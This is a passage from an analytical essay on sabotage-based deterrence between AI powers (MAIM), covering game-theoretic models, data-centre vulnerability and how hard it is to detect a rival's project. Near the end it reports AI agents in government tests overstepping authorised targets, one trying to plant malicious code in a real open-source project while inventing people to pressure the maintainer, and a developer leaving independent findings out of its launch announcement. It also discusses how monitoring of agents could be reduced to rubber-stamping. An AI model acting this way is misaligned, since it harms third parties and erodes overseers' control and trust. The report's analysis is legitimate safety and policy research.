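| 100 | 20 | 0 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 97% |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | −20 | 92% |

In every row, racing costs 10 and successful sabotage ends the project. Changing what the state expects from restraint shifts the threshold for deterrence by more than 40 percentage points, which is more than changing the punishment does. A threat therefore needs to come with a credible assurance that if the state holds back, its rival will too, and the sabotage will not happen.

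Such assurances are hard to give. Delaney suggests that the United States could set rules that forbid its AI models from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. He is more hopeful that China would limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack data centres would probably accept that deal, since attacking them while continuing to develop its own AI would probably provoke escalation.

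### What a threat can do if the rival races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that threats are useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state learns from repeated small acts of sabotage that its rivals are increasingly alarmed. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods give it a reason to choose safer ones. Threats also force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it is hostile and can consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They don't believe that a state expecting all this would race at any cost.

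Their most persuasive argument is that threatened sabotage can change how a state develops AI. Suppose a state can attempt an intelligence recursion, with a prize of 100, or improve its models more slowly under human direction, with a prize of 60. Either project requires spending 10. Without sabotage, the state would choose the recursion. But if rivals would sabotage a recursion 80 percent of the time and the slower project only 30 percent of the time, with a punishment of 20 for either, the recursion loses 6 on average and the slower project gains 26. The state would then still develop AI, but avoid the method most likely to end in loss of control. This works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart.

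The argument about protection is weaker. If a state can cut the chance of sabotage from 70 to 50 percent by spending another 20, racing becomes more attractive, with an average gain of 10 instead of 6. The state has less money for research, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but its project is harder for rivals to stop. Hardening a project also doesn't prove hostile intent. Mazarr recommends it for purely defensive reasons, and a government that has just suffered several acts of sabotage would want better protection whatever its plans. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to work quickly and secretly, since a state that finished first might be able to prevent any attack.

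Sabotage might also reduce the value of the prize. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. If the armed forces could no longer trust the model, its owner would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance. In the illustration, cutting the prize from 100 to 40 lowers the bar from 75 to 50 percent when the punishment is 20. A false claim would be easy to make, but American officials might ignore it for that reason.

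A threat works only if the racing state believes it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff. American hawks might also see backing down as weakness. But he thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could say the slowdown was for the safety of America's own AI. That explanation would make it easier to stop, because stopping would look less like surrender.

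A state could also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. It might train a slightly larger model every few months and give AI systems slightly more of the research each time. No single step would seem to justify a war, and the last might be very close to a full recursion. Delaney and Abecassis both raise this problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being precise. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Delaney points out that NATO countries have no exact rule about when they would shoot down Russian jets and drones, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that they never would. These examples show ambiguity discouraging the worst behaviour. They are less reassuring about gradual AI progress, because flying a military drone into another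 country is already a hostile act, while training a slightly better model is ordinary business.

### The incentive to race without sabotage

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) separates the incentives that a threat of sabotage would have to overcome, although its model includes neither sabotage nor inspection. In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

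If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > the shared cost.

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the difference in payoff between being first and second. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the extra chance is 20 percentage points and the difference is 80, so the advantage of accelerating is 16. The table gives the results for a small shared loss and a larger one, also with invented numbers.

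| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With a shared loss of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a loss of 25, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too. This is a coordination game, because each player wants to match the other.

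But mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns, and no shared cost, however large, changes this. Once a rival accelerates, the danger exists anyway, and a country that holds back only gives up a better chance of being first. With a cost of 25, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same (16 divided by 25). With a cost of 160, 10 percent is enough. Fear of AI therefore makes cooperation easier, but each country still needs some reason to believe that the other shares the fear and will act on it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments need a common assessment of the risks and ways to verify each other's restraint.

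In this model, unlike the earlier illustration, a little sabotage can deter a state from racing. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and sabotage cuts a lone accelerator's chance of being first from 70 to 60 percent. Its payoff falls from 66 to 58, which is less than the 60 it would get from mutual caution. A modest delay is enough because a cautious country keeps an even chance of winning the prize, whereas in the earlier illustration a state that holds back gives up the prize completely.

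This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that slowing a rival matters, although it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both accelerate. The comparison also shows that the disagreement with Rehman and colleagues is about what restraint means. Mild sabotage may be enough to secure careful development, but getting a state to stop for good while others might continue requires a threat that is nearly certain or very severe.

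Abraham and colleagues acknowledge some limits that affect this conclusion. They assume both countries see the same risks and rewards, but Chinese and American officials may see quite different ones. They also note that a latecomer may benefit from a leader's work. If *B* rose from 20 to 60 because AGI was easy to copy, the advantage from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8, and even a shared cost of 10 would turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

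### What changes when the race goes on for years

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and both countries then earn something from ordinary progress. Abraham and colleagues first assume that each country picks one pace and keeps it. Under that assumption, caution is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away, as long as the cautious country earns more in the meantime than it would by accelerating alone.

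That condition may be hard to meet, since a company that releases better models sooner will usually attract more customers. Countries do better when they can respond to each other. In what game theorists call a grim-trigger strategy, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Each country therefore has to weigh the short-term gain from breaking the agreement against all the later rounds of racing.

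In the earlier case with a shared cost of 10, suppose each country earns 5 per round when both are cautious and 3 when both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. If *p* is 90 percent, staying cautious is worth 105 in total and breaking the agreement is worth about 83. If *p* is 30 percent, staying cautious is worth about 62 and breaking the agreement about 64. So, as in RAND's model of mistrustful rivals, a deal that holds while AGI is distant may fail as AGI gets close.

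The punishment here is only a return to racing, and it works only if the other country notices the violation. Sabotage could be a stronger punishment late in the race, when a slower rival has little time to catch up. But a state considering a violation would know that the rival had only one or two chances to act.

### When both sides sabotage from the start

MAIM's supporters want states to use sabotage only against a bid for dominance. In a June 2026 RAND paper, Root describes how states might use it more widely. He models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in a single round the dominant result is mutual sabotage, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

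In that equilibrium, China would damage American projects whether or not the United States held back, so its threats would give the United States no reason to hold back. Sabotage can deter racing only if the saboteur stops when its rival complies, and in Root's single-round game neither side has an incentive to stop.

Most of his extensions strengthen the incentive to compete. He adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, which raise the stakes of falling behind. He then lets the countries play repeatedly, and next gives each the option of a preemptive strike to try to stop the other. Only the last extension, in which dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

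Root's result for repeated play is the opposite of the more hopeful one from Abraham and colleagues, and both are possible in game theory. If players know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Open-ended play can sustain cooperation only if players care enough about the future, and it can also sustain hostility. Repeated play therefore won't make MAIM work unless the two governments have some way to settle on cooperation.

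There is little historical evidence for choosing between these models. Abecassis pointed out in 2025 that, apart from export controls, no state had visibly used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, are a partial substitute. He reports that in two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but neither stopped, and the contest settled into a fairly stable pattern. Abecassis had not seen a session in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

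The pattern is much closer to Root's mutual sabotage than to the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce. It also gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja, since a slower race leaves more time for safety research if the sabotage does not slow that research too. But if both sides lose three months a year, neither gains on the other, and both still have the same reasons to race.

Exercises like these are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked and showing how quickly a reasonable step by one team can alarm another. They cannot measure how often real governments would behave the same way. Players do not risk death, prison or losing an election if they choose badly, so a real president might be far more cautious about a missile strike than a researcher playing the role. The results also depend on the designers and referees. If the rules assume that a cyberattack delays a project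 by a few months, the exercise cannot show whether a real attack would end it. Abecassis calls his evidence a limited sample.

### Attacking too early

The threat of sabotage could also lead a frightened government to attack a project that was no danger to it. Rehman and colleagues warned that this could happen because intelligence about a rival's progress would be poor and there would be no obvious moment to act. They expected each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

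Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 large training runs are real bids. A spy agency flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other runs. It will flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so about two in three of its warnings will be wrong.

Suppose that a government would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and 20 from a successful strike, through retaliation and the risk of war. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid is about 32 percent, so the average loss from waiting is 32, compared with 20 from striking. The government strikes, knowing that it will probably hit an ordinary project. If it thought it would lose only 50 from the rival's dominance, the average loss from waiting would be 16, and it would hold off. The same intelligence can therefore lead a government to strike or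 to wait, depending on what its leaders believe AI can do.

According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to develop it will keep its lead.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well. A state holds back because it expects its rival to treat it better than if it raced. If the rival might also mistake ordinary projects for racing and attack them, the state has less reason to hold back.

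Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this danger. They even suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They rely on the milder steps on the escalation ladder to keep a mistaken report from leading to a missile strike.

Smaller attacks would reduce the harm from each mistake but would probably increase the number of mistakes. In the example above, where a strike has a cost of 20, a government attacks only if the chance of a real bid is above 20 percent. If a limited cyberattack would work just as well at a cost of only 5, the government would act at any chance above 5 percent. Many small attacks might be safer than one large one in peacetime, but they would be much more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan. Delaney adds that once fighting over Taiwan had begun,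 attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish to Chinese leaders.

Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments on AI. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk. Supporters of MAIM cannot avoid this dilemma by keeping quiet, because nobody will believe a threat of sabotage from a government that does not fear its rival's AI.

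## Can a state detect and disable a rival's project in time?

To stop a rival's AI project, a state has to find the site, work out what the machines there are doing, and disable them before they finish. Finding the site is usually the easiest step. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that frontier models depend on hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in specialised data centres. A complex planned for Abu Dhabi would need 5 gigawatts of power, more than two Hoover Dams can produce, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Satellites can detect a building site that large, and a foreign government can watch the suppliers of its chips, generators and cooling equipment.

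### What a building doesn't reveal

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. From the outside, chips running those agents look the same as chips answering customers' questions. A company could therefore begin an intelligence recursion in buildings it already owned, with chips it had bought for ordinary business.

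Foreign analysts can test a model once a company releases it, but testing won't show how much the model has sped up work on its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal this and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. A rival without sources inside the company would have to guess the size of the speedup.

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold develops this into a general objection to MAIM. He accepts that states should watch computing power, chips and data centres, but he thinks new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, none of which needs a new building, could matter just as much. He adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that the work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would also have good reason to spread false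 information that understated its progress.

His main example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. This shows that a government can miss an important advance even in a country it is watching. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a bid for dominance, because R1 brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders, not far ahead of them.

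Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed projects. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might attack because they thought China was racing to build superintelligence. If China found a much better model design and kept it quiet, the US might do nothing until it was too late.

He recommends tracking more signs of progress, which would reduce one of these errors but could increase the other. In the earlier example, a spy agency caught 45 of 50 real bids for dominance, but about two in three of its warnings were wrong. If the agency waits for a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, it will flag about 40 real bids and 10 ordinary projects, so four in five warnings will be right. But it will miss about 10 real bids instead of 5, and its warnings will come later. A government that fears permanent subjugation may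 not accept those risks in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The United States and China also differ in how easy they are to watch. Arnold thinks China has the easier task in some ways, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society puts more limits on counterintelligence. But China has at least a dozen American laboratories to follow. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate, although American analysts can learn a good deal from the many models whose weights those companies publish.

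Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of Gladstone AI, the firm behind the 2024 licensing plan, make a stronger claim in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Drawing on interviews, many of them anonymous, they say that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. OpenAI told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the claims about its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Perrigo that China's intelligence services are far more capable than the criminal gangs that have already stolen secrets from the chip company Nvidia.

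If Harris and Harris are even roughly right, the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States more than China, because Washington can't attack a project it hasn't noticed. China also might not use its spies' good access to keep a balance. Former intelligence officials described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China sees that an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the laboratory, and gives the stolen work to Chinese companies to finish. The spying and sabotage that MAIM relies on would then help China win the race.

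### A red line inside a laboratory

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the start of a recursion as the red line, but this is hard to see from outside and may come too late. Abecassis argues in MIRI's critique that waiting until a rival has put automated researchers to work means waiting until the last possible moment. The same system might write ordinary software one month and design a weapon against a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. He thinks a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

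Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and think the months or years they expect would leave plenty of time. Whether there would be plenty of time depends on which end of their range is right.

Suppose spies need two months to be sure a recursion has begun, leaders need a month to agree on a response, and a cyberattack takes another month to prepare. If the recursion takes a year, the attacker has eight months to spare. If it takes three months, which is also within Hendrycks and Khoja's range, it ends before the attack is ready. Preparing the attack in advance would save a month but still leave no margin.

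Escalating step by step also takes time. If the attacker tries four kinds of sabotage and waits a month after each to see whether its rival backs down, the eight spare months shrink to four. A government that thought it had only weeks would be tempted to skip the milder steps, which are supposed to keep the conflict under control.

A model can also become more capable after its main training is over. Abecassis notes that further training and better software around a model can add abilities that its developers did not foresee. A rival that watched only for the next giant training run might miss these gains.

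Hendrycks and Khoja also defend rough red lines by comparing them to the law, which often uses words like "reasonable" and still influences how people behave. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but they think governments could start with a rough line and make it clearer by talking to each other. The comparison leaves out the courts. A judge can make a binding decision when two people disagree about what was reasonable, but nobody can do that for Washington and Beijing if they disagree about whether a company has started a recursion.

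Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if a recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could agree on earlier lines and use inspections to check them. This would give states more time to act, but it depends on inspections that rivals have not yet agreed to.

### Where on the scale would a rival act?

Anthropic has published figures that give some idea of what a rival would look for. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. The table uses Mint's account of the results.

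| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Little or nothing | Under 10% |
| AL3 | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Between 64% and 74% |
| AL4, or "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, with a human supervising | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, from spotting the problem to putting the solution into use | None |

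Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent only six months later. This rise does not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of a recursion, because people still supervised all of the work.

Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads are rough estimates based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's own work may distort the results. A foreign government without access to those records would have even less evidence.

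It could also be hard to tell when human supervision had ended. Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Staff give the agents their tasks and supervise the results, but no team could read a billion decisions. A company could assign each project a manager who approved whatever the agents proposed. The work would still formally be at AL4, and a rival whose red line was "no human involvement" could not point to a clear violation.

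A company-wide average can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a small group let AI systems design and train new models without human help, while the rest of the company worked as before. The index might hardly move, even though the red line is supposed to forbid exactly this activity.

Most of the speedup may also come late. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. Research would go about 1.3 times as fast with a quarter of the work automated, twice as fast with half, ten times with 90 percent, and a hundred times with 99 percent. Anthropic's index doesn't measure quite this, since Claude takes time to do its share and also helps people with theirs. But the company's own estimate is similar for now. Its August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic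 Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In this simple model, automating half the work only doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies it by ten. A rival that waits for a dramatic change in the pace of American AI may therefore not see one until humans do very little of the work.

The index also doesn't measure how much time remains. Claude's share would reach 90 percent near the end of 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but it could get there early in 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does. A government planning an attack would want to know whether it had two months or twelve, and two measurements are not enough to tell which path the share is following.

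A rival would find it hard to justify an attack when AI leads 26 percent of the work, because people are still in charge and research is less than twice as fast. If it waited for the first fully autonomous work, it might have too little time to act. A government that wanted both a good reason and some time would probably have to choose a point in between, perhaps when AI led more than half of the work and its share was still rising quickly. No clear event would mark that point, because the company would be doing only slightly more of what it had done the month before.

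The index gives each side some support. Hendrycks and Khoja can point out that the change has taken months and that anyone who reads the news could follow it, while Abecassis can note that it has been gradual, with no obvious moment for a rival to object. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, which would help everyone see what is happening. But if a foreign government threatened to attack any company above 60 percent, such a company would have a strong reason to stop publishing or to falsely report a figure below 60.

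### Are data centres easy to disable?

Advocates of MAIM say a large data centre can't be hidden, buried or defended at a reasonable cost. The best-known evidence on defence comes from Harris and Harris, who visited a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that an attack costing around $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

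The attack would therefore cost one dollar for every $100,000 of data centre. But the estimate comes from one visit and the judgement of a few experienced people, and nobody has tested the attack. Harris and Harris have also left out the details, for good reason, so outsiders can't check them. The estimate does have some other support. Perrigo reports that officials and data centre operators told Harris and Harris of an attempted attack on a similar site that would have put it out of action for months if it had succeeded.

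Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. An owner can protect a site against a small group with a $20,000 budget without making it safe from the Chinese army. MAIM needs roughly this kind of site, one that resists terrorists but not great powers. If sites still lack this cheap protection, they are currently exposed to both.

Repairs may take longer than the damage alone would suggest, because many important parts are on back order for years and some come mostly or only from China. Harris and Harris expect China to slow deliveries if it wants the parts for its own data centres or wants to keep an American one out of action. China could then prolong an outage without attacking again, and could blame the delay on a factory backlog.

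Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would reliably stop a project, because the owner can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training to another one. The shortage of parts weakens their point about rebuilding, but a developer with several large sites can continue training elsewhere without waiting for repairs.

Tampering with the training itself would probably cause a shorter delay. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely as it learns and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. If they notice the fault after ten days, they lose those ten days plus the time it takes to find the cause. To cause a six-month delay, a saboteur would have to succeed about 18 times, and the engineers would become more suspicious each time. An unnoticed fault could do more harm, but it would not work as a warning.

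Burying a data centre is expensive but may be possible. According to Hindustan Times, a gigawatt of AI data centre costs at least $50 billion, including the chips, so the 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion. If putting it underground added a fifth, the extra cost would be at least $50 billion. A company that only wanted to sell AI services would be unlikely to pay that, since its competitors could build on the surface, but a government that believed world dominance was at stake might.

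Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Delaney thinks defending American computing against sabotage would take long enough to give China a chance to catch up. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard. Harris and Harris expect that moving the production of key parts to the United States or its allies will take years. Existing sites will therefore probably remain exposed for some years, but a government that started now could make the next generation of sites much harder to attack.

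Even Harris and Harris don't expect to make a data centre impossible to damage. They want security good enough that the United States can tell who attacked it and threaten to retaliate. They also want an American superintelligence project to include operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues also start from the vulnerability of data centres, but they hope for restraint.

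### What happened when states tried

The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to MAIM, is a useful test because the attackers had good intelligence, used both secret and open methods, and faced a much weaker country.

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI says it probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. Outside estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the damaged machines and installed thousands more. Abecassis thinks a similar attack on AI chips would be even harder to spread widely, because companies run different equipment and could shut it down when they noticed the damage.

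In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including a plant built inside a mountain at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar and suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors. The attack damaged the programme but also made what was left harder to monitor, a serious drawback for any strategy that depends on watching a rival. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme in negotiations have not succeeded so far.

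Past attacks on nuclear projects have had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in a larger, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. An attack is more likely to end a project if the country has one important site and little ability to replace it. In this respect, the United States and China are much more like Iraq than Syria, and they are far richer than either.

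In 2026 Iran itself sent drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf, the day after the United States and Israel began a new war with strikes on Iran. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Such sites have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but they have no defences against missiles.

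More than six months after Iranian strikes, damaged Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, Hindustan Times reports. Amazon had restored only five services at each, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Harris and Harris estimate that a physical attack can put a data centre out of action for half a year, but these outages are much better evidence because they actually happened.

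The disruption of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf is weaker evidence that an attack can stop an AI project. Amazon divides its data centres among 39 regions, and it told customers in the Gulf to move their work elsewhere. The AP found that the disruption was local and limited, although banking apps and other services in the region went down. A developer with spare chips in another country could likewise move its research there.

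The attacks also came during a war, from a country already under bombardment, so they don't show that China would risk hitting data centres in the United States in peacetime. The Gulf sites were within 200 miles of Iran, and the United Arab Emirates faced more than 2,800 drones and missiles during the war. American sites are far from China, which would have fewer ways to strike them openly and much more to fear from retaliation.

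The reaction was partly what critics of MAIM would predict. Emirati officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences. OpenAI has yet to sign a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex, where it was to be the first tenant. But Microsoft is still building a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and both Microsoft and Amazon plan to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. The danger has made some investors more cautious about where they build, but it has not led the industry to build less.

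### Which projects are most exposed?

A project is easiest to detect and disable when it depends on one very large, visible site that can't be replaced quickly. The table compares this arrangement with other ways of organising the work. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

| Project | Can a rival find it? | Can a rival disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| One giant site that trains a frontier model | Yes, probably during construction | Yes, for months or longer |
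| Several large sites that can take over from one another | Yes | Only partly, unless it attacks most of them |
| Research agents in ordinary commercial data centres | It can find the buildings but may not recognise the work | Only by disrupting many customers too |
| A buried and well-defended government site | Probably during construction, but later work is hard to see | Only with a major attack |
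| A small project with much better algorithms | Perhaps not | Yes, if it finds the project |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that building an underground site could provoke an early attack, perhaps before anyone has trained a dangerous model there. But a government that has just lost a data centre to an attack will want to build its next one underground.

An attack delays a training run less when the work is spread across several sites. Suppose a developer divides a three-month run among ten equal sites, and an attacker disables six. If the work can move smoothly to the other four, the run takes seven and a half months instead of three. The attacker needed six successful attacks on a nuclear power to gain four and a half months. A single successful attack might have gained six months or a year if all the work had been at one site.

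Distance makes it harder for chips to work together on one training run, so spreading them out would slow the developer somewhat even in peacetime. Research agents are easier to disperse because they can work separately. As AI systems take over more of the research, a growing part of a frontier project may therefore consist of these agents, which are the hardest part to find and stop. Delaney notes that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could still damage computing across a whole country and set AI back by years, but using one would bring a government very close to nuclear war, if it did not start one.

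Better algorithms would have a different effect on each of the dangers that MAIM is meant to prevent. Delaney argues that a state's chance of dominating its rival depends on how far ahead its AI is, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not be enough by itself. If so, large data centres would still matter, because a developer with 100,000 chips could use the same improved methods as one with 3,000 and stay ahead. A state that wanted to dominate others would therefore probably still need big sites that its rivals could see and attack.

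A laboratory doesn't have to lead the field to lose control of an AI system. If a few thousand chips were one day enough to build a system that nobody could control, a small laboratory could cause a disaster. A foreign government would have to find that laboratory among thousands of ordinary users of computing power, and the laboratory's own government would have a much better chance of finding it first.

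## Do government tests and rules catch dangerous systems in time?

A laboratory's own government is better placed than a foreign one to find a dangerous project, but it still has to recognise the danger and act before the project causes harm. The best public evidence on whether a government can do this comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured a steep rise in the hacking skills of frontier models in 2026. The institute also discovered by accident that some of these models would target strangers to finish a task.

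### What public testers found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

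The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences. The model failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial machinery.

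AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release, which a regulator that tests a model only once could miss. But ten attempts are too few to prove that the model improved on the company attack. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, so the rise from 3 to 6 on that attack might be luck. The industrial result is better evidence, because no model had finished that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had varying results in small samples. It finished the company attack in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later figures.

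AISI responded to the April result by advising organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep good logs, and by planning harder simulations with active defenders. Egan and colleagues want this kind of early warning from government testers. But AISI cannot make a developer delay or change a model, so Anthropic still decided what to do with its model.

OpenAI and AISI got opposite results when they tested which of two OpenAI models was more likely to exceed its limits, which shows why it matters who does the testing. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra also drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal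 coding tasks. In AISI's test, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the limits of the task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, The Next Web reported in September.

Both sets of results can be correct. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so a more skilful model may score worse even if it tries no more often, and the conditions also differed. But Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, so anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that Astra's tendency to overstep was solved. OpenAI did describe the findings in the longer technical document that accompanied the launch, so it knew about the behaviour and released the model anyway, with its filters on.

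### The July test that went wrong

AISI's most important finding of the year came from a test that had another purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to compare an older simulated network with a new one, so it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Each agent had to break into the simulated network, for example to find protected data. The testers gave the agents live internet access to download tools, and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

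Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left messages and accounts online, which later agents found and used.

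| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

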